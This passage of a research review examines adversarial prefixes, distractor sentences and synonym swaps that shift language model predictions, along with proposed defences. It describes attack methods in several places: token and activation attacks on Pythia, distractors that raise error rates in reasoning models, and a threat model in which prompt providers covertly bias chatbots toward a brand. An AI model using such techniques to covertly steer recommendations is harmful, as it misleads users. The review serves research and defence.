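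The amount of searching also differs greatly from that in the feature-based experiments. At each of the longer prefix lengths, the search tested up to 34 batches of 768 prefixes, or about 26,000 candidates, for a single prompt and target. Its success rates therefore can't be compared directly with those of high-interference prefixes.

### A bound for one attention layer

A search can find a prefix that produces a given prediction, but a failed search doesn't prove that no such prefix exists. Bhargava and colleagues proved a theorem that can rule out such a prefix for a single attention layer. It follows from the fact that attention weights add up to one.

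Before the weights are scaled to add up to one, let the prompt's tokens have a total weight of $g$ at some position, and let each of the $k$ prefix tokens have a weight of at most $e^{\alpha}$. The prefix then receives at most this share of the attention:

$$\frac{k e^{\alpha}}{g + k e^{\alpha}}$$

If each prefix token can contribute a vector of length at most $C$, the whole prefix contributes at most this share times $C$. Meanwhile the prompt keeps at least the remaining share, $g / (g + k e^{\alpha})$, of the output it would produce alone. Now take the part of that output that is perpendicular to the desired vector, and call its length $r$. The prefix has to cancel this part, and it can't do so if what remains of $r$ is larger than anything the prefix can contribute. Multiplying out the common denominator gives the condition under which the desired output is unreachable:

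$$r > k\,\frac{e^{\alpha}}{g}\,C$$

With the invented values $e^{\alpha} = 2$, $g = 20$ and $C = 3$, a prefix of ten tokens can't cancel a perpendicular part longer than 3. Twenty tokens raise the limit to 6. A larger $g$ lowers the limit, since the prompt then holds on to more of the attention. (Bhargava and colleagues write that a larger $g$ may make outputs easier to reach, but their inequality implies the opposite.)

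The theorem assumes the prefix tokens' vectors have limited length, which is realistic because a vocabulary is finite. $C$ and $\alpha$ follow from this limit and from how strongly the layer's matrices can stretch a vector. But $\alpha$ describes the worst case, in which every vector lines up with the direction of greatest stretch, so an output that passes the test may still be unreachable. If $\alpha$ is 10, for example, $e^{\alpha}$ is about 22,000 and the bound rules out very little.

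The theorem also covers only one attention layer, without the feed-forward network or later layers, and its "output" is a set of vectors rather than a predicted word, so it can't show which of Falcon's 330 unreached targets are unreachable. Bhargava and colleagues describe extending the theorem to several layers as an open problem.

### Fixing an output token by changing tokens or activations

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how many input tokens an attacker needs for each output token. Fort tried to make Pythia-70M continue a prompt of 40 random tokens with a random target string of one, two or four tokens. Fort replaced the prompt's tokens one at a time from the start, testing all 50,304 tokens in the vocabulary at each position and keeping the best. This overwrites part of the prompt, which is equivalent to putting a prefix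 before the remaining tokens.

| Length of the target | Replaced tokens needed for 50% success | Output tokens per replaced token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 11.7 | 0.085 |
| 2 tokens | 16.7 | 0.120 |
| 4 tokens | 33.4 | 0.120 |

Fort averages the last column to 0.12 and concludes that it takes about eight input tokens to fix one output token. The 2025 conference version, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, gives the same figure. But Fort seems to have weighted the three estimates by their squared errors, which gives the least precise one the most influence. The usual weighting, by the inverse of the squared errors, gives about 0.093, or 11 input tokens. For a single target word, the measured value of 11.7 is the relevant one in any case.

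Editing activations was far more powerful. Fort optimized a vector over 300 steps and added it to the first token's activations, directly after the embedding layer. One such vector could control about 24 consecutive output tokens in Pythia-70M and more than 100 in the 1.4-billion-parameter version. In the smaller model, moving the edited token up to 100 tokens away from the target made no visible difference.

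Fort explains the gap by counting bits. Choosing one of 50,304 tokens provides $\log_2 50{,}304 \approx 15.6$ bits of control. In Pythia-70M, an activation has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits, about 525 times as many. If control over the output were proportional to control over the input, editing one activation should be about 525 times as effective as replacing one token. The measured factor is about 200 using Fort's average and 283 using the result for single-token targets. This is fairly close for such a simple theory, although a model probably doesn't use all 16 bits.

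The comparison also explains why results from activation steering transfer so poorly to text. Directly after the embedding layer, an unedited position in Pythia-70M can hold only one of 50,304 vectors, and an edited vector will almost never match any of them. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) extends this point to steering in general and proves that a steered activation almost surely corresponds to no prompt. A prefix may still produce the steered prediction, because many different internal states put "Paris" first and the prefix needs to produce only one of them.

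### Why the two studies report such different numbers

A success rate of 97% with at most ten tokens need not conflict with a need for eight to twelve tokens per output token, because the two studies measured different things.

| | Bhargava and colleagues | Fort |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 8–32 tokens from Wikipedia | 40 random tokens, partly overwritten |
| Target in the main result | the article's real next token | random tokens |
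| Model size | 7 to 40 billion parameters | 70 million parameters |
| What the figure reports | share of targets reached with at most ten tokens | number of tokens at which half the attempts succeed |

The 97% applies to targets that suit the prompt, whereas Fort's targets almost never do. The closest match to Fort's work is the experiment with random targets, where Bhargava and colleagues reached 46.4% with at most ten tokens. Fort reached 50% with 11.7 tokens. These results agree surprisingly well for models that differ in size by a factor of 100. The agreement could be partly luck, because Fort's search never changed a token after choosing it, and a more flexible search might have needed fewer tokens.

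For someone who wants to promote a particular word, how well the word fits the context therefore matters more than the average prefix length needed. For the text "In the next weekend we will go to", a search should be able to make "Paris" the top prediction with a short prefix. Making "photosynthesis" the top prediction might take a dozen prefix tokens, and the search could fail.

### Tokens that can never come first

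The output layer can make some targets impossible to put first, even with an unlimited prefix. Suppose that a token's column $u_t$ in the unembedding is a weighted average of other tokens' columns, with positive weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to one. Its logit is then the same average of their logits, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it:

$$z_t = \sum_i \lambda_i z_i \le \max_i z_i$$

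Some models have tokens that no prefix can make the top prediction, because at least one other token always scores as high or higher, whatever the model's internal state. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched for such tokens in 150 public models by checking whether any internal state could give each token the highest score. They found some in 13 of the 143 translation models and none in the seven language models. The affected tokens were mostly rare or garbled pieces of text.

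The problem can occur only when there are more tokens than dimensions, but it doesn't always occur then. If all columns have the same length and point in different directions, a state along a token's own column always ranks that token first, because the state's cosine similarity is 1 with that column and lower with every other. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) makes the more general point that a narrow output layer restricts which sets of probabilities a model can produce, but doesn't by itself restrict which token can come first.

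This limit is therefore unlikely to matter for ordinary words. Even an affected token can become more probable and enter the top ten, and a model that samples from its probabilities can still output it. However, the test by Grivas and colleagues allows any internal state, including states that no text produces, so a token can pass even if no prefix can make it the top prediction.

### What a failed search means

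Anyone can run the model to confirm that a prefix found by search works, but a failed search is little evidence that no suitable prefix exists. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a review of this research, therefore treats the results of prompt searches as a lower bound on the reachable set.

In AutoPrompt, the search missed a better prompt for questions about capitals. BERT answered correctly 40.2% of the time with the tokens the search found, and 73.9% of the time with the handwritten "is the capital of". The search had five or seven positions to fill, enough for those four words and some filler. It probably settled on tokens that no single swap could improve, or on tokens that suited its training examples better than the test questions.

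The same could have happened with the random targets in Falcon. A search that tests about 26,000 of more than $10^{48}$ possible prefixes can easily miss one that works. Testing all of them is infeasible, so experiments alone can't show that no working prefix exists.

*GenCtrl* (2026) statistically estimates the set of reachable outputs instead of searching for the best prompt. It bounds how far the estimated set can be from the real one, and it found that current models are seldom controllable, even on simple tasks. This is compatible with the high success rates for single words, because controllability means being able to get any wanted output from any starting point, which is much harder than finding a prefix for one suitable word after one known prompt.

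### Prefixes on other models

A search fits the prefix to one model, so the effect may disappear on another. Wallace and colleagues tested this on four models, including BiDAF and QANet, that answer a question by copying a phrase from a paragraph. They added a prefix containing a particular person's name to the paragraph and counted how often each model gave that name as the answer to a "who" question. All four models predate large language models.

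| How they found the trigger | BiDAF | QANet | ELMo-based model | Character-based model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search on BiDAF alone | 48.3% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| Search on several models | 34.4% | 28.9% | 7.3% | 33.5% |

Searching on several models made the trigger weaker on BiDAF but stronger on all the others. Transfer also varied with the question type. A trigger for "why" questions succeeded 31.6% of the time on BiDAF and 49.7% of the time on the ELMo-based model, which the search had not used.

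Other triggers transferred almost perfectly. In a task where models classify whether one sentence follows from another, adding "nobody" to the front of the second sentence cut accuracy from about 90% to below 1% on sentences that did follow, even for a model that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of the search. They trace the effect to a bias in the training data that the models shared. As with overlapping features, a prefix seems most likely to transfer if it exploits something that several models learned from similar text. Bhargava and colleagues searched separately for each model, so their success rates don't show how well a prefix found on Falcon would work on Llama.

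### Unreadable text that carries meaning

Prefixes found by search often look like nonsense to people but can still carry information that a model uses. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) used a search to turn ordinary passages into strings that look like noise, then asked models questions about them. The models retained 82.0% of their original accuracy on one set of questions and 61.6% on a set of simple mathematics problems. The strings also worked on models that were not used in the search.

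A string of fragments might therefore affect a model's predictions the way the phrase "a list of French cities" would. One way to check is to ask the model what the string is about, or to test whether the string also raises the probability of "Lyon" and "Marseille".

Readable words in a gibberish prefix can also contribute to its effect. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) had a language model write system prompts that look like line noise, to place before graduate-level science questions. The prompts still contained a little English telling the model to answer directly, pick a letter and use a certain format. Those few words could account for any change in the answers, so the natural control is the same English without the noise.

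## From shifted probabilities to changed answers: how fragile the output is

Making a target the most likely next token is harder than bringing it into the top 30, but neither result shows whether a user would get a different answer. A prefix can have four grades of effect:

| Effect | What has to happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed probability | The target becomes more likely | "Paris" gains 0.011 |
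| Entry into the top 30 | The target overtakes the 30th token on the list | A city moves from rank 35 to rank 28 |
| Changed first choice | The target overtakes every other token | "cat" rises from 1% to 90% |
| Changed answer | The finished reply differs in content | A chatbot recommends another brand |

The first three concern a single token, and the fourth the whole reply. They usually get harder in this order, but a reply can change even when the model's first choice of token stays the same. For example, a model that continues "She always dreamed of owning a small cafe in" with "the" may go on to write "the heart of Paris". A different first choice can also be harmless, as when a reply opens with "Certainly" instead of "Sure".

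### What a probability of 0.002 amounts to

In a realistic case from Niu and colleagues, putting a random word before questions about capital cities raised that word's average probability in Llama-3.1-8B from 0.00003 to 0.002 and lowered the right answer's from 0.82 to 0.74. The 0.002 average overstates the probability of a typical word. The average logits imply a probability of about 0.0001, so a few words with much higher values must have pulled up the average.

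Suppose that a target enters the top 30 with a probability of 0.002 while the leading token has 0.74. A model that samples from these probabilities will output the target once in 500 tries. The chance of seeing it at least once in 100 tries is

$$1 - 0.998^{100} \approx 0.18$$

To draw level with the leading token, the target's logit would have to rise by another $\ln(0.74/0.002) \approx 5.9$.

Entry into the top 30 can matter more if the model uses truncated sampling, which discards unlikely tokens before drawing one. In top-k sampling, the model keeps the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. With k = 30, the token at rank 31 cannot be drawn. A prefix that raises its probability from 0.0019 to 0.0020 could move it to rank 30. If the top 30 tokens then hold 0.95 of the probability, its chance of being drawn rises from zero to 0.0020 / 0.95, or about one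 in 475.

Other common settings make the same token less likely. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens only until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, such as 0.9. The leading token already has probability 0.74, so a few runners-up could fill the rest and exclude the target. A low temperature also favours the leader. A temperature of 0.5 doubles all logits before softmax, which squares the ratio between any two probabilities. The leader becomes about 137,000 times as likely as the target, instead of 370 times. Rank 30 is a meaningful cutoff only if a service ends its list there.

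A small shift in token probabilities has more chances to change the answer in a long reply. In a hypothetical example, if inserted text adds a 0.0001 chance of an error at each of 1,000 tokens, and the model never corrects itself, about 10% of replies will go wrong. A measurement at one position could easily miss this effect.

### A task check with edited activations

*Signal in the Noise* reports only one check on an ordinary task, and it tested edited activations, not prefixes. Gong and colleagues reduced 174 steering vectors for place names in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to a quarter of their strength and tested the steered model on 500 questions from HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible ending for a short description. Without steering, the model answered 77.2% correctly. Of the 174 vectors, 149 lowered the accuracy and 25 raised it. The average loss was 2.77%, or about 14 questions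 if that figure is in percentage points and 11 if it is relative to 77.2%.

The researchers hoped for a small loss because they wanted to know whether steering could go unnoticed. They recorded whether the answers were right, but not whether they had shifted towards places. They also didn't compare the vectors with random ones of the same length, which might have done as much damage. Because they tested every vector on the same 500 questions, a few borderline questions could account for many of the 149 losses.

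Some vectors reduced accuracy by less than 1% and still made place names more likely. After the sentence about the cafe, one of them raised the probability of "Paris" to 0.13, making it the third most likely token, still behind "the" at 0.36 and "a" at 0.28. With plain sampling, the model would write "Paris" next about once in eight tries, but if it always picked the most likely token, it would still write "the".

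There seems to be no published test of feature-based prefixes on a model released in 2026, so evidence about changed answers has to come from other kinds of inserted or altered text.

### Irrelevant text and wrong answers

*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) describes early attacks on a question-answering model that selects operations such as "next", "last" and "min". The researchers identified words, such as "not", that pushed the model towards particular operations, and built phrases around them that added no content to the question. Four of these phrases combined lowered the model's accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%. As a control, the researchers tested equally empty phrases made of words with little influence on the model. These lowered accuracy only to 27.1%, so the choice of words mattered far more than the presence of extra text.

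Random words can change answers too. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022) reports that three random words changed 4.0% to 21.0% of the answers from classifiers built on BERT, depending on the task. The researchers also used a different model to find two kinds of three-word triggers, and the stronger kind changed 27.4% to 45.5% of the classifiers' answers. Some triggers, such as "Email Cancel Send", look like leftovers from web pages, and the researchers blame unclean training data.

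In 2023, Freda Shi and colleagues inserted irrelevant information into grade-school arithmetic problems. According to Niu and colleagues, language models that could solve the original problems sometimes failed on the longer versions, an effect researchers now call distraction.

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for distracting text that causes wrong answers from reasoning models, which write out a solution before they answer. They had GPT-4o revise mathematics problems, up to 20 times each, until a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, gave a wrong answer. This worked for 574 of 1,618 problems, and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 also gave answers marked wrong on 114 of the revised problems. But when people checked those 114, they found that only about 60% had kept their original meaning and that R1 was actually wrong on about 80% of that group, or roughly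 55 problems.

From these cases, the researchers extracted three sentences that could follow any problem and tested them on 225 new problems. The table shows the factor by which each sentence multiplied the error rate of R1 and of a smaller Qwen model trained on R1's outputs.

| Added sentence | R1 | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| A remark that cats sleep for most of their lives | 1.0 | 1.24 |
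| A question whether the answer could be around 175 | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

Rajeev and colleagues write that the remark about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* reported that similar phrases tripled that chance. According to the table, the remark had no effect on R1.

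The tripling comes from the last row, where R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%. A problem counts there if *any* of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, so the model had three chances to fail. If 1.5% is the error rate for a single try, three independent tries without any added sentence would produce at least one error on

$$1 - 0.985^3 \approx 4.4\%$$

of problems. The same calculation for the smaller model gives 8.2%, compared with a reported 8.0%. Errors tend to recur on the same hard problems, so the true figures for three plain tries are probably lower, but much of the threefold increase could simply come from the extra tries.

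The single sentences are more informative. The two that affected R1 both contain a number. One suggests a wrong answer, much as direct insertion does, and a model could mistake the other for a condition in a problem about money. The sentence unrelated to any calculation had the smallest effect, though on the smaller model it tied with the sentence that suggests a wrong answer.

The added sentences could also make replies longer. R1's reply was more than twice its original length in 16.2% of cases, compared with 32.5% for the smaller model and 9.9% for OpenAI's o1. Part of this increase is chance, since replies to an unchanged problem also vary in length. Longer replies cost more and take more time even when the answer is right. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest.

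### Small changes in wording that favour a brand

A seller could get chatbots to recommend its product without causing them to make mistakes. In *LLM Whisperer*, Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues (2024) studied how the wording of a prompt affects which brands, countries or political parties a model mentions. In one case, paraphrasing the prompt took a model from never mentioning a target to always mentioning it. Because paraphrases can noticeably change a prompt's meaning, they then tried replacing a few words with synonyms. They scored candidate prompts by how likely the model was to produce words linked to the target, such as "MacBook" for Apple.

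The best replacements raised the share of replies that mentioned a target by up to 78.3 percentage points, though typical gains were smaller. In a user study about shopping, half the participants received altered prompts and half received the originals. The altered prompts didn't arouse suspicion, but they made the model recommend the target brand more often and made participants more likely to notice that brand.

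These are changed answers, the fourth grade of effect, and they came from words with no evident connection to the brand. But the researchers changed the prompt itself instead of adding a prefix, and they chose the words by their measured effect, without looking at features. The result makes it more plausible that an innocuous prefix could change a recommendation, though it doesn't show that feature overlap is a good way to find such a prefix.

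### Who could use the effect?

Lin and colleagues considered attacks by a prompt provider, which could be a website that collects ready-made prompts, a browser extension that improves a user's wording, or a shopping chatbot that suggests questions. The provider can test prompts in advance but can't change the model's weights or system prompt. Naming the brand in the prompt would be the most effective method, but the user might see it and wonder why it is there.

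A high-interference prefix hides the target but may still look suspicious. Most people would notice "(placement from placement)" at the start of a question about weekend plans, even if they couldn't guess its purpose. Synonym replacements hide the target without looking suspicious. A company that writes a chatbot's hidden system prompt, by contrast, has little need for disguise, because it can tell the model directly which brand to recommend.

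Feature-based prefixes would therefore be most useful for text that nobody reads but that a filter checks for forbidden words. An attacker who can query the model many times could probably find a stronger prefix by searching. The remaining advantage of the feature-based method is that it requires no access to the target model, since the attacker can choose the tokens using small public models.

Small effects may still matter at scale. If a chatbot answers a million shopping questions and a prefix raises the probability that it mentions a brand by 0.01 in each, the brand gets about 10,000 additional mentions, and no single user would notice. But the prefix would have to raise the average probability over many different questions, and high-interference tokens have so far had only a small advantage over random ones.

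### Removing or diluting the inserted text

The simplest remedy is to avoid the text. Lin and colleagues recommend warning users against prompts from untrusted parties. Warnings take little effort, but they depend on users heeding them and knowing whom to trust.

A system can also remove irrelevant text automatically. Niu and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by Yoran and colleagues to do this with a second model that checks whether one text supports another. Such a filter should catch a prefix like "(placement from placement)", which is unrelated to the prompt by design. A list of French cities before a sentence about a trip looks relevant and might pass, although its effect is weaker than that of direct insertion. The filter requires running a second model, and it may also remove helpful text. Llama-3.1-8B completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and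 "football", but adding a sentence about Russian in Russia before the prompt made "Spanish" the top prediction. Across questions about national languages, even sentences about unrelated facts raised the right answer's average probability from 0.23 to 0.56, perhaps because they showed that the question called for a fact.

Another idea is to run the prompt several times, each time with a different neutral text in front, and average the probabilities. There seems to be no published test of this as a defence. Suppose that the suspect prefix shifts the target's log-probability by $s$ and that each neutral text adds an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average over $n$ runs then has an expected shift of $s$ and a standard deviation of

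$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Averaging sixteen runs cuts the random error to a quarter and takes sixteen times the compute, but it doesn't reduce the attack's effect. It would therefore help researchers measure a prefix's effect more than it would protect users. To weaken the attack, the system would have to vary or remove the suspect text. Paraphrasing the whole prompt might work against synonym replacements, which rely on particular words.

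### Switching off attention heads

Niu and colleagues tested a remedy, which was to switch off the attention heads that promote words from the context. In one example, they put the false statement that Germany's capital is Moscow before a question about the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" and "Moscow" ranked second and fourth among the model's predictions. With 36 of the model's 1,024 heads switched off, the two cities fell to ranks 53 and 68. Across all test questions about capitals, the distracting city's average rank fell from 37.5 to about 1,290.

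They describe the cost as small. Accuracy on tasks such as spelling correction and translation fell by 3 percentage points at most, but this measure counts an answer as right if it is among the top three predictions. If only the first choice counts, the results are more mixed:

| Question type | All heads on | 36 heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Country of a landmark | 72.0% | 54.5% |
| Kind of person who does a task | 67.0% | 53.5% |
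| Headquarters of a company | 71.0% | 63.5% |
| Language of a country | 37.0% | 60.3% |

Niu and colleagues consider the first-choice figures too unstable to use, because a question can have several right answers. An apple, for example, can be red or green. This objection is weaker for landmarks, since most are in only one country. A remedy for changed answers should also be judged by its effect on first choices, and the loss of 17.5 points there is substantial.

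Switching off the heads for capital cities gave only partial protection on other types of question, so a general defence would have to switch off more heads or choose them for each question. More importantly, switching off heads that promote words from the context may do nothing to stop a high-interference prefix, because such a prefix doesn't contain its target.

### Training models with less overlap

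If overlapping features cause the problem, training could try to separate them. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, did this with Gemma 2 2B. They took an SAE with 65,536 features and trained it further with a penalty on overlap:

$$\frac{\|a - \bar{a}\|}{\|a\|} + \lambda \sum_{i<j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2$$

The first term is the relative reconstruction error, and the second grows with the squared overlap between each pair of feature directions. They then inserted the SAE into the middle of the model, kept its decoder fixed, and trained the rest of the model further on mathematics problems to adapt it to the SAE.

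No penalty can make all the features perpendicular. For $n$ directions in $D$ dimensions, the average squared cosine similarity is at least

$$\frac{n - D}{D(n-1)}$$

With 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, the typical overlap is at least 0.02, about the same as for random directions. The penalty can remove only the unusually strong overlaps that someone choosing a high-interference prefix would look for.

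The penalty didn't significantly change the model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics. To test whether the penalty made features easier to control separately, Miller and colleagues switched off the feature for one first name and switched on the feature for another, in 3,960 combinations of names and problems. The new name appeared in the solution 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without one. Other measures were less clear. The share of the original solution that remained after the swap rose only from 0.763 without a penalty to 0.773 with the strongest one, and the two weaker penalties reduced it.

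These results concern edited activations. Miller and colleagues leave open whether the method makes a model less vulnerable to adversarial inputs. The method also requires further training of both the SAE and the model, which may lose other abilities even if it does well in mathematics. Cleaner features could help an attacker with access to the model's internals, since they make steering more precise.

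Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a related remedy in *Beyond Interpretability*, using single-meaning features, which each respond to only one kind of thing. They trained image classifiers on ordinary features and on two kinds of single-meaning features. On clean images from ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the better kind matched the ordinary features' accuracy of 66.8%. With strong random noise added to the images, it reached 33.3%, and the ordinary features reached 28.9%. On another image set, CIFAR-100, the same method lowered accuracy by 1.8 points when the training labels were clean.

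Random noise is a much weaker test than a deliberate attack, and single-meaning neurons don't guarantee small overlaps between features. Zhang and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence for language models. When they trained Llama-2-7B-chat further, a sparse training method improved performance on new tasks and better preserved the model's earlier safety training. They did not test whether the method made the model's predictions less sensitive to inserted text.
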